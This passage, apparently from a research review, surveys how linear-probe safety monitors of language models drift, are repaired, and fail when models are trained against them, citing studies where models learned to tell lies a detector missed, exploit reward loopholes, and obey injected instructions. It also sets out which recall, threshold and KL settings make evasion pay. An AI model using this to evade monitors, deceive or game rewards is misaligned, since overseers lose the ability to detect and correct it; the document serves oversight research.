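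Following instructions is harder for a probe to learn than the other two concepts because training on one kind of conversation carries over less well to other kinds. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for following instructions. When the training conversations matched the kind in the test, such as unjustified refusals or answers that contradict a supplied document, about 11 examples gave half of the improvement for following instructions, close to the 7 needed for the other two concepts.

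A developer can run the same check before relying on a small sample by training the probe on one kind of example and testing it on the others. If dishonesty resembles following instructions in this respect, thirty examples of a single kind of lie could produce a probe that works well on that kind and poorly on others. A model trained against the probe might then learn to tell a different kind of lie without having to change how it represents the first kind.

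## Whether a changed model loses the signal or the monitor stops reading it

A developer who has fitted a monitor to a small labelled sample would like to keep using it after the model changes. If the monitor catches fewer cases after the change, the model may no longer represent the monitored property, or may represent it in a direction the monitor doesn't read. The monitor may also have been measuring something else from the start. An operator could mistake any of these for evasion.

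### How often ordinary updates break a monitor

Duan trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful prompts, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse, using at most about 600 labelled prompts for each probe. Duan then froze the probes and applied twelve kinds of update to the models. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. The other seven used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small extra matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In three of the seven, Duan merged the extra matrices into the weights after training. In one, called QLoRA, Duan trained the matrices on top of a quantized model.

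Duan's study covered 2,520 cases, one for each combination of model, property, update, layer and training sample. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more, which Duan called a large drop, in 1.9% of cases after quantization, 43% after LoRA, merged or not, and 54% after QLoRA. About one in seven probes had an AUROC below 0.70 after fine-tuning, which Duan counted as unusable, but none did after quantization.

These 2,520 cases overlap a good deal, because they come from only two models and LoRA broke almost exactly the same monitors whether or not Duan had merged it into the weights. The percentages are therefore less precise than they would be with 2,520 independent cases, but the gap between quantization and fine-tuning is very wide and appears in both models.

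The monitored property mattered almost as much as the kind of update. Over all twelve updates the results were:

| Property | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 5% false alarms | Large drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −13.8 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | −8.7 points | 35.9% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −6.9 points | 21.0% |
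| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | −1.7 points | 7.9% |

The monitors that were weakest at the start lost the most, and part of that is due to the scale. If the scores of positive and negative examples follow two normal curves of equal width, with centers *D* standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(*D*/√2)

Losing a tenth of *D* takes a probe from 0.993 only to about 0.987, but takes one at 0.848 to about 0.823. The median change in the table is roughly a third of *D* for personal information and less than a tenth for requests the model should refuse, so the two monitors still differ on this scale. Duan suggests that something as specific as a phone number may occupy directions in which activations vary little, and that fine-tuning displaces these more easily than a broad distinction such as harmfulness. Some of the fine-tuning also taught the models to remove personal information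 from text. But training a model's refusals hardly disturbed the refusal monitor, so retraining a behavior need not break the monitor for it.

AUROC also misses some failures completely. None of Shire and Kim's comparisons would count as a failure by Duan's criteria. In the comparison most relevant to evasion, they moved a probe from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, and its false-alarm rate fell sharply. The share of harmful prompts it caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its AUROC only slipped from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator watching the alarms would have seen half of the detections disappear, although the probe still ranked prompts nearly as well as before and nothing had rewarded lower probe scores.

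A modest shift in a monitor's scores can substantially change its false-alarm rate. If scores on harmless prompts follow a normal curve, a threshold set for 1% false alarms lies about 2.33 standard deviations above their average. An update that lowers every score by half a standard deviation cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.23%, and one that raises them by the same amount increases it to 3.4%. Shire and Kim used this relationship to build a check that needs no new labels. It runs stored harmless prompts through the updated model, measures the average and spread of their scores, and uses these to estimate the new false-alarm rate. Across layers in the first phase of their study, the check flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the rest. A rule based on AUROC flagged 2% of the cases with such changes.

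### Why a rotated signal can still reach the old probe

Duan's success with refitted probes indicates that most of the signal had moved. It is less clear how far the signal has to move before a frozen probe fails. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using 450 prompts. Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to two descendants of each model, a chat version and a version trained on the written reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. In the descendants, the direction from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the probes' AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a separate set of prompts.

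The damage was somewhat less than simple geometry predicts. If the activations for the two classes form equal round clouds, the separation *D* along the old probe's direction shrinks with the cosine of the angle between the old and new probes. A turn of 30 degrees would leave 87% of *D*, lowering an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.89. In the four models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the angles implied that the old probes would keep 82 to 86% of the separation available to new ones, but they kept 88 to 98%.

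The likely reason is that the difference between the average safe and unsafe activations can change direction by gaining a new component while keeping the old one. Suppose this difference is (2, 0) and the probe's weights are (1, 0). If an update changes the difference to (2, 1.15), it has turned by about 30 degrees, but the gap in the probe's scores is still 2. A new probe could also use the second coordinate if it helps to tell the classes apart. Tsatsos treats this explanation as exploratory because it rests on four models.

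Tsatsos's more reassuring results agree with Duan's better than they seem to. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a collection in which harmless requests contain alarming words, and Duan used the same collection for the refusal monitor, the most stable of the four. Larger rotations can do much more harm, as did the 73-degree rotation that Llorente-Saguer measured in Gemma-3. A developer has to test whether a monitor still works, because the angle alone isn't enough to tell.

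### Repairing a monitor without labels

If an update has only moved the signal, a developer can translate the new activations back into the old coordinates and keep the old probe. This suits a monitor built from a few hard-won labels, because the translation needs none. It works as follows:

1. The developer runs a set of ordinary prompts through both the old model and the updated one, and records the activations at the probe's layer. Each prompt *i* gives a pair, *hᵢ* from the old model and *hᵢ′* from the new.
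2. The developer fits a matrix *A* that brings each new activation as close as possible to its old partner.
3. When the updated model processes a real conversation, the developer multiplies its activation by *A* before applying the old probe, so the total inside the sigmoid is *w·*(*Ah′*) + *b*.
4. The developer tests the repaired monitor on labelled examples kept from before the update.

Duan does not say how to fit *A*. Shire and Kim tried two standard methods. Ridge regression chooses the matrix that minimises

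Σ |*Ahᵢ′* − *hᵢ*|² + *λ*|*A*|²

where the last term discourages large entries. The Procrustes method only allows *A* to rotate or reflect the activations.

Suppose a prompt's old activation was (3, 1) and the probe's weights are (1, 0), so the score is 3. An update rotates every activation by 90 degrees, so this one becomes (−1, 3) and its score becomes −1. The fitted *A* rotates it back to (3, 1), and the score is 3 again. The extra step takes almost no computation, because *w·*(*Ah′*) equals (*Aᵀw*)*·h′*, where *Aᵀ* is *A* with its rows and columns swapped. The developer can calculate *Aᵀw* once and use it as the weights of a new probe.

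Duan tested the repair on 216 cases, with different prompts for fitting the map and testing the probe. In 105 cases the probe had not fallen far enough to need repair, and the map repaired all of the other 111. A probe counted as repaired if it regained at least half of the lost AUROC or ended above 0.70. This standard was lenient, but most results were much better than it required. Probes for personal information, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, as did random rotations.

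This is stronger evidence for drift than refitting alone. A new probe trained on labels might get the right answer from a different feature, but Duan fitted the map without labels and left the probe unchanged. If the update had erased the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts from the activations, no map could have restored it.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, got a similar result with small models that were still being trained. Classifiers fitted to these models fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, and failed completely on models trained from a different random start. A map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations, again without labels, restored the classifiers in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss. Recovering the rest required stretching or mixing the activations along 16 to 64 directions, so the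 drift is only partly rotation.

A repaired monitor still needs a new threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests, the ridge map kept the AUROC high but left the false-alarm rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 comparisons. The Procrustes map did so in 13 of 27. The repair also preserves any faults in the original probe. If that probe detected full stops instead of harmful requests, the repaired one will too. To make the repair, the developer must still have the old model or its stored activations for the same prompts.

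None of the updates in these tests rewarded the model for a low monitor score. A model trained to evade a monitor might encode ordinary text as before and change only the activations that accompany misconduct. If the developer fitted the map *A* on ordinary text, the fitting data would not contain that change, so *A* would probably not undo it.

### When a new probe fails as well

One experiment in Dingeto's study also produced a real loss of signal. Dingeto trained small models to move their activations closer to a rough reconstruction of those same activations. The reconstruction kept the gist but dropped the specifics. After this training, the models predicted text as well as before, but newly trained probes could no longer recover details that earlier probes had read. A translation map does not help when the signal is lost in this way.

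Most losses are probably partial. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models lists that paired names with tasks, and fitted probes to read which task belonged to a given name. During reinforcement learning on programming problems, the accuracy of a frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted at the later stage reached 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. The information had become harder to read, at least with a linear probe at that position, even though the training did not reward the model for hiding anything from a probe. So if refitting only partly restores a probe's accuracy, that doesn't prove the model is concealing information.

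### Honest examples leave the label ambiguous

The tests so far assume that the probe measured the right thing to begin with. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a developer can be wrong about this even when the probe gets perfect results on honest examples.

Jayabahu's models play a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. In training, a model received 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 points for lying to a rival, with penalties for the reverse. Each prompt used two new letters to stand for 0 and 1, to stop a probe from simply predicting the next letter.

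Suppose the developer fits a probe for the truth only on conversations with allies, where the true bit is always the answer the game calls for. The labels for the truth and for that answer are then identical, so the sample can't determine which of them the probe tracks.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Let *t* be +1 if the bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and let *a* be +1 or −1 for the answer the game calls for. Imagine that the activation contains just these two numbers. A probe with weights *w₁* and *w₂* gives the score

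*w₁t* + *w₂a*

With an ally, *a* equals *t* and the score is (*w₁* + *w₂*)*t*. The weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) both give a score of 3*t*, which is always right. With a rival, *a* equals −*t* and the score is (*w₁* − *w₂*)*t*. The weights (2, 1) now give *t*, which is still right, but (1, 2) gives −*t*, which is wrong every time. In general, on conversations with rivals,

AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the answer called for = 1

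so an AUROC far below 0.5 means that the probe predicts the required answer very well.

After reinforcement learning had taught Gemma-2-9B to lie to rivals every time, its last-layer activations still held the true bit in a form that a linear probe could read. Probes fitted on allies alone had an average AUROC of 0.006 for that bit on conversations with rivals, over three training runs. When Jayabahu added rival conversations to the sample, labelled with the true bit, the new probes reached 1.000 on the same test activations.

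The mistake matters most for a lie detector that compares the probe's reading of the truth with the model's answer. If the probe instead tracks the answer called for, and the model gives that answer, the two match and the detector raises no alarm. A developer might conclude that the model had learned to conceal what it knew, when the fault was in the sample used to fit the probe.

Honest examples don't always lead to the wrong probe. In two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the probes fitted on allies reached 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals. In several of the models where the last-layer probes failed, a probe fitted on allies at an earlier layer was perfect, so trying other layers may help. But a developer with no examples of lying couldn't know which layer to trust.

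The comparison between 0.006 and 1.000 also favours the mixed sample, which contained about 700 conversations, compared with about 350 for allies alone. Jayabahu did not test samples of equal size. The mixed sample also required labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that has not yet been caught lying.

A more basic weakness is that the prompt stated the bit. The probe may have read a copy of the prompt, which would be weak evidence that the model keeps track of the truth while lying. Jayabahu also tested a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe did no better than guessing up to layer 16 and was perfect by layer 24, so the model had computed the bit by then. But this model lied to rivals only part of the time, and three attempts to train a model with reinforcement learning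 to lie about such a bit failed. The probe's accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the bit. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the trained Gemma's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

### When frozen and refitted probes disagree

Refitting a probe can change its scores for reasons that have little to do with the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals, without changing its weights, and tested probes on the rival conversations. A probe fitted under one reference wording and then frozen had an AUROC between 0.875 and 1.000 under the other 14. This suggests that the model wasn't hiding the truth under those wordings, even though the AUROC of probes refitted on the ally conversations under each wording ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Under one wording, both the frozen and the refitted probe were perfect on allies, but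 on the same rival conversations the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe scored 0.080.

This reverses the usual advice to trust the refitted probe. The frozen probe did better here because the model had not changed, while each new fit to honest examples could produce a different mixture of the truth and the required answer. But freezing isn't always safer. Mixed probes fitted on prompts that stated the bit and then frozen fell as low as 0.282 on prompts where the model had to infer it, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

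A developer can separate the two effects by testing the old and new probes on both the old and new models, as *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) does for models trained to play different characters. If each probe works only on its own model, the new model encodes the signal differently. If one of the probes is poor on both models, the developer fitted it badly. In that study, the weights of the old and new probes pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine of about 0.97), yet switching probes changed the average scores about as much as switching models did. If the test examples don't include misconduct, the results will be ambiguous in the same way as those from Jayabahu's game.

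### Probes that read the situation instead of the coming action

A similar ambiguity arises with AI agents that use tools. An attacker can hide an instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads, and a monitor should raise an alarm if the agent is about to obey. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) tested this on 280 office tasks with Qwen2.5-7B. In 40 tasks there was no attack, in 99 the agent encountered an attack but did nothing unsafe, and in 141 it chose an unsafe action.

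Sinha first trained a probe to tell the unsafe cases from all the others. It raised an alarm before the action in all 141 unsafe cases, but also in all 99 cases where the agent resisted the attack. It had mostly learned to detect the attack. Its AUROC was 1.000 for telling attacked but safe cases from clean ones, but only 0.672 for predicting which attacked cases would end in an unsafe action. Such a monitor could mislead a developer, because it would keep raising alarms even if training taught the agent to resist attacks. It might also miss the same unsafe action when no attack was present, which would look like evasion.

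Changing the training sample helped, as it did in Jayabahu's game. When Sinha trained a probe only on attacked cases, so that it had to separate obedience from resistance, the AUROC for predicting the model's next action rose to 0.853. But a classifier that only counted words in the visible text reached 0.855, so the activations did help predict the action, but no better than the text did in this test. When Sinha asked the model to predict whether it would comply, the AUROC was 0.615.

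The same careless contrast had different effects on other models. With Mistral-7B, the resulting probe predicted the action fairly well but tended to give attacked cases lower scores than clean ones. With OLMo-2-7B, the probe detected both the attack and the coming action. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that worked on one model will measure the same thing on another.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, found better advance warning in a different setting, where one agent repeatedly asked another for a secret it had orders to keep. A probe on Qwen3-32B, applied just before each reply, caught 82% of the replies that leaked the secret, at a threshold set to flag 5% of replies in conversations without such pressure. It was much worse at predicting leaks further ahead. It also flagged disclosures that the rules allowed, so it detected that the agent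 was about to reveal something, whether or not that broke a rule. Here too, a classifier trained on the words did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.96 to the probe's 0.98.

Probes for harmful requests have the same fault to some degree. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. A model could stop triggering these false alarms by getting better at distinguishing a prompt's tone from its content, which would be an improvement.

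### How much numerical noise matters

Scores can also change when nobody has touched the model, because rounding depends on the numerical precision in use and on how many conversations the system processes at once. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran 768 probes for spam and film-review sentiment on three models under different settings. When the probes read the end of an identical prompt, only 0.076% of their classifications changed.

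The effect grew once the models began to generate text. When two words are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the text then continues differently. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.12 to 0.15% where the generated words still matched. None of 201,960 verdicts changed when the models used more precise 32-bit arithmetic and only the number of simultaneous conversations varied. The verdicts that did change in the other runs went equally in both directions and hardly affected AUROC, so this kind of noise can't explain a sustained fall in a monitor's scores.

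Small changes can still be harmful. In the 16-bit format that caused most of the divergence, changing the number of simultaneous conversations moved activations by about 1% of their length. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that simulated drift of 1 to 2% was enough to make safety classifiers fail. The two percentages may measure different things, and the direction of a change probably matters more than its size. A shift that moves every score the same way can push many of them across a threshold, but Khatri found that rounding errors had no consistent direction.

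### What a falling score shows about concealment

To claim that a model is hiding something from its monitor, a developer needs evidence that the behavior continues, that the old monitor could detect it before the model changed, and that the information is still in the activations. A drop in the monitor's score doesn't establish any of these. Successfully refitting the monitor establishes the third, so the model probably hasn't stopped representing the property. But this isn't evidence of evasion rather than ordinary drift, because refitting also succeeds after updates that had nothing to do with the monitor.

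The pattern of scores may not distinguish evasion from drift either, even though evasion seems more likely when only the scores for misconduct fall, and drift when the scores for harmless examples fall too. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training against a frozen probe lowered the scores of harmful and harmless replies together, while the two groups stayed separable. The effect of this deliberate pressure on the activations looked much like the accidental shift that halved the detections of Shire and Kim's probe on Mistral.

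The best evidence comes from how the developer trained the model. If the probe's score influenced training, the developer can train a second copy on the same data without that influence, then apply the original probe and threshold to both copies. If the monitor fails equally on both while the conduct continues, drift is enough to explain the failure. If it fails only on the copy trained against it, pressure to lower the score is the likely cause.

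## What happens when a model is trained against a monitor

A developer who trains a model against a monitor hopes to improve the model, but may end up with a monitor that no longer works. The risk depends first on how the monitor's score is used in training.

### Gradients and finished replies

When a probe's score is part of the training loss, its gradient pushes the model's activations directly against the probe's weights, whether or not the replies improve. A monitor that only scores or ranks finished replies provides no such gradient, so training only makes better-scoring replies more likely.

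Wehner and Fritz tried both methods on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training. They asked it to respond to toxic online comments and fitted each probe to 500 of its replies, using labels from a text classifier.

To test the first method, Wehner and Fritz trained the model on 10,000 toxic comments. This alone raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%. When they added a probe's score to the loss as a penalty, the share was 35%, or three fewer replies in the test set of 100. Much heavier penalties did not reliably lower it further. The penalty only slightly weakened the monitor. The probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after training without the penalty, and refitted probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty lowered the scores of toxic and harmless replies alike, which preserved their ranking but meant the threshold had to be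 lowered.

The second method was direct preference optimisation, or DPO. The original model wrote five replies to each prompt, and the probe picked the reply with the lowest score as "chosen" and the one with the highest as "rejected". Training then minimised

loss = −log σ( *β* [ log(*π*(*y⁺*)/*π₀*(*y⁺*)) − log(*π*(*y⁻*)/*π₀*(*y⁻*)) ] )

Here *y⁺* is the chosen reply, *y⁻* is the rejected reply, *π* is the probability the model in training gives a reply, *π₀* is the probability the original model gives it, and σ is the sigmoid function. The constant *β* sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. The loss falls as the chosen reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The probe doesn't appear in the formula because it is used only before training starts.

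Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. Afterwards the results were:

| What ranked the replies | Toxic replies | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probes remained accurate when they had chosen the training pairs, but were less accurate when the text classifier had. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training encourages a model to keep whatever features separate chosen replies from rejected ones. That seems unlikely to explain the difference, because the model learns only from ranked text in both cases. The classifier may have caused the difference instead, since Wehner and Fritz also used it to decide which replies counted as toxic when they tested the probes. A model trained to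 get low scores from the classifier may have learned to write toxic replies that the classifier misses, and a probe that correctly flagged those replies would get a lower AUROC.

The experiment can't settle this, because Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with one random seed and call their results noisy. Toxicity is also easy to recognise in the text, so a model trained on ranked replies could get a low score simply by writing politely.

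### What a monitor misses during training

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* tests a harder case, in which successful lies receive a higher reward than the truth. Cundy and Gleave imagine a company whose cheap labellers prefer a deceptive answer unless someone points out the deception, and whose expensive labellers always recognise it. The company pays the expensive labellers to check a small part of its data, fits a lie detector to their labels, and then sends them only the answers that the detector flags.

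For this test, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 conversations. Each pairs some facts and a question with one truthful answer and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer to the chief financial officer is that nothing unusual has happened. Their detector, a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, reached an AUROC of 0.993 after they fitted it to 5% of the data, roughly 3,000 examples.

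A truthful answer was worth 1 point, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. The chance that a simulated labeller preferred the lie was

Pr(lie preferred) = e^(*R*_lie) / (e^(*R*_lie) + e^(*R*_truth))

where *R* is the number of points. This gives 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one, although Cundy and Gleave put the second figure at 5%.

The most profitable strategy is therefore to tell only lies that the detector misses. Lying indiscriminately is much less attractive. If the detector has recall *r*, a model that always lies without adapting to it earns on average

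2(1 − *r*) − *r* = 2 − 3*r*

which beats the 1 point for honesty only if *r* is below one third. At a recall of 57%, for example, it earns 0.29. With a detector of that quality, lying pays only if the model learns which lies get through.

Whether models learned to evade the detector depended on the training method. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and a reward model trained to predict the labellers' preferences scored them. When the detector's recall was below about 70%, the trained models lied in more than 85% of their answers, and the detector missed nearly all of these lies. When recall was high, the models were mostly honest. One model that Cundy and Gleave trained with a detector that had 95% recall lied in 8% of its answers.

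Under DPO, the models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of recall. Llama lied in 22% of its answers before any of this training, so the result is less impressive than it sounds, but it is still far better than 85%. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. A model in reinforcement learning can try several answers to the same question and find out which scores best, while DPO gives it one fixed pair of answers.

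They could also make reinforcement learning safer by holding the model closer to its starting point. Training maximised

reward − *β* × KL

where KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a mostly honest reference model. With a recall of about 70%, a large *β* brought the share of lies close to zero, and a small one produced models that told undetected lies about 90% of the time. With a recall of about 90%, *β* mattered much less. Developers who reduce this penalty to let a model learn faster may therefore be removing a safeguard.

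The threshold for raising an alarm matters for the same reason. At a false-alarm rate of 1% the detector caught 91% of lies, but at 0.1% it caught only about 68%. A company that lowered its false-alarm rate to save on expert reviews could therefore end up training a dishonest model where the earlier setting had produced honest ones. A small sample makes this more likely. In the simple model of a fitted probe described earlier, 100 labelled examples gave a recall of only 59% at 1% false alarms. The recall needed to keep the model honest will differ between tasks, and in Cundy and Gleave's tests it rose when the reward model was more accurate.

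The company could save more money by penalising every flagged answer without asking an expert. In a preliminary test, this worked about as well up to a recall of 90%. Above that, lying increased again in some runs, perhaps because false alarms on honest answers gave the reward model extra information about the detector.

The outcome of training depends on the pattern of a monitor's mistakes as well as its recall. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model earn full marks without solving them. They compared real monitors with artificial ones that took the correct label and flipped it at random in 10% or 30% of cases. The artificial monitors prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

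A model can't learn to exploit random mistakes. With the artificial monitor that was right 90% of the time, cheating earned about 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, and no particular way of cheating could improve the odds. A real monitor makes the same mistakes repeatedly, so a model can learn which kinds of cheating it misses. A probe fitted to a small sample is especially vulnerable because the part of its weights that comes from chance patterns in the sample stays fixed throughout training. A probe's accuracy before training doesn't measure this vulnerability.

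Whether a model learns to cheat also depends on how hard the problems are to solve honestly. When Wong and colleagues replaced some of the hard problems with easier ones, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%. This supports Nanda's earlier argument that a monitor doesn't need to be as robust when the model can do well honestly.

### A frozen copy or the model in training

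Cundy and Gleave's detector always read a frozen copy of the original Llama, which protected it against shifts in the trained model's activations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used the same safeguard in a system that trains a model to correct its own false claims. Their system is a detailed example of the company's approach.

They gave Gemma-3-12B questions that call for long factual answers. One probe marks each factual claim in an answer and a second estimates whether it is false. If that estimate reaches 0.7, the system asks the model to stand by the claim, correct it or retract it. Two further probes then supply the reward:

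- A correction earns its probe's estimate of the chance that it fixes the error, kept between 0.1 and 0.95. If it is not specific enough, it can earn at most 0.65.
- A retraction earns its probe's estimate minus an adjustment *λ*, kept within the same limits and multiplied by 0.65.
- A vague response, or one that stands by the claim, earns 0.
- An unreadable or badly formatted response earns −0.2.

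For example, if the probe gives a retraction 0.8 and *λ* is 0.1, the reward is 0.7 × 0.65, or about 0.46. The system raises *λ* when more than 40% of responses are retractions and lowers it when fewer are, which stops the model from retracting everything.

During training, all four probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The frozen copy also judged whether responses were readable and specific, so that the model couldn't earn a high reward with nonsense that got the desired probe score. A KL penalty discouraged large changes to the model, although Prasad and colleagues reset the penalty's reference point to the current model every 192 steps.

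The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims on its own. The system also inserted corrections into the answer as the model wrote it. These corrections directly accounted for 13 points, and they made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for another 35. So most of the benefit depends on keeping the monitor running after training.

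The probes mostly kept working after training. The monitoring probes had read the frozen copy during training, but in the final tests Prasad and colleagues ran them on the trained model's own activations. They report that when the system left answers as they were, the probes caught 62% of false claims before training and 61% afterwards. When the system inserted corrections, the figure fell from 62% to 56%. The reward probes, which had been under more direct pressure, picked the best of 32 candidate responses just as well from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's. This shows that they could still rank responses, but an alarm would also need a threshold that still worked.

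Training had one bad effect that these figures don't include. When the monitor wrongly flagged a true claim, the model stood by the claim in 29 to 44% of cases before training but almost never afterwards, because standing by a claim earned no reward. The monitor raised only about one such false alarm in an answer of some 60 claims, but a less accurate monitor could have taught the model to abandon many true statements.

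Most developers would also have a less accurate monitor. Prasad and colleagues fitted the reward probes to about 489,000 corrections and 138,000 retractions, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had labelled, usually with the help of web search. Their results are good evidence for having a monitor read a frozen copy of the model, but not for doing so when the monitor is fitted to a small sample.

A frozen copy requires more compute, because the developer has to run every reply through a second model. Wong and colleagues instead applied their probes to the model being trained. They used the scores only as a penalty in reinforcement learning, with no gradient through the probe, and ran each experiment with ten different seeds. Most runs still ended in cheating, and the models' activations changed in ways that lowered the probe's score. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In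 Training*, Nanda had said that nobody knew how much harder it is to break a probe without gradients. These results suggest that removing the gradient is not enough protection when the probe is applied to the model being trained.

Wong and colleagues measured the change by running the same reply through the original model and the trained one and comparing the probe's scores. The text is identical, so any difference in the scores must come from the activations. A developer who still has the original model can use this check without labels.

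Screening, which drops flagged replies from the training data instead of penalising them, had a clear advantage in the check, as the probe's scores for the same text did not fall. It did not stop all cheating, because a model could still be rewarded for cheating that the probe had missed from the start. Heavier penalties suppressed cheating better but tended to change the activations more. At the heaviest setting, with a penalty proportional to the probe's score, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

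Training against a probe can also stop a model from cheating but damage the probe. Wong and colleagues fitted a probe to examples of cheating from three unmonitored runs, then used it in training. It suppressed cheating when they repeated those three runs and in seven new ones. The probe's scores for the same text did not change in the repeated runs, but in the new runs they fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, which a developer would have missed by looking only at the model's behavior.

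Better probe design also helped on other tasks, but by different amounts. In a medical chat task, a faulty reward favored agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. A lower threshold, easier questions and screening cut this behavior by 22 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to about the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. In a biography-writing task, similar changes to the probe method cut invented facts by only 9 points. The probe caught 68% of cases in its training data but only about 30% of the inventions that emerged during reinforcement learning.

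The type of probe may also matter. The probes that withstood reinforcement learning in Gupta and Jenner's study pooled scores or used attention across tokens, instead of scoring each token separately. But the probes in Wong and colleagues' study used attention too, so this design doesn't guarantee that a probe will withstand training.

### Keeping some monitors out of training

A developer who trains against one monitor can keep another aside to check the result. In Wehner and Fritz's study, the weights of probes fitted to different samples of 500 replies had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. If training shifts an activation directly against one probe, the score from a second probe at that angle falls by only a quarter as much, so the second could still raise an alarm after the first had stopped.

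This protection is weaker if the monitors have the same blind spots. Wong and colleagues also trained models against a judge, a separate language model that reads the text of each reply. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%. Given this result and the warning about unseen monitors in *Neural Chameleons*, a held-out monitor should differ from the training monitor in more than its random sample. Nanda points out that nonlinear probes might still work when linear ones fail, and that probes for one concept might still work when probes for another fail.

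When labels are scarce, setting some aside for a held-out monitor makes the monitor used in training less accurate. In the earlier simple model, a probe fitted to 100 examples was 90% accurate, and splitting the examples equally between two probes would reduce each to about 83%. The developer could instead fit both probes to all 100 examples, using different layers or methods, but then any flaw in the sample would affect both. The developer also has to avoid using the held-out monitor to make decisions about training. If the developer keeps changing the training until this monitor stops raising alarms, the process selects for models that the monitor misses, even though its score never enters the loss.

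### Refitting and testing after training

Refitting worked well for Wehner and Fritz's probe-trained models, but it becomes harder when training succeeds, because fewer positive examples are left to fit on. A sample of 500 replies contains about 70 positive examples if 14% of replies are toxic, but only about five if training cuts the rate to 1%. The developer can partly make up for this by running old positive examples through the trained model. Those examples won't include any new form of misconduct the model learned during training, so the developer still needs examples the trained model produced.

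Labels are also needed to tell a good result from a bad one. One of Cundy and Gleave's reinforcement-learning models lied in 93% of its answers, nearly all of which scored below the detector's threshold. Many of these lies scored well above ordinary truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them. But a DPO model that told the truth in 85% of its answers also had raised scores, and a lower threshold would have flagged many of its honest answers. The scores alone did not show which model was dishonest. Cundy and Gleave found this out by having GPT-4o compare the answers with the facts in each conversation, which agreed with human judgments 91% of the time.

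The developer should also check replies that the monitor did not flag, because any successful evasion would be among them. The calculation Gao used for false alarms applies here too. If the developer checks 299 randomly chosen unflagged replies and finds no misconduct, it can be 95% confident that the rate of misconduct among unflagged replies is below 1%. A model that writes a million replies a day could still produce almost 10,000 undetected cases daily.

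## Whether a model can change its own activations on request

A model's activations for a sentence depend on the earlier conversation, so they can change even when its weights don't. If a model could use this to lower a monitor's score while still lying, the monitor could fail even if nobody had trained the model to evade it.

### The dispute over privileged access

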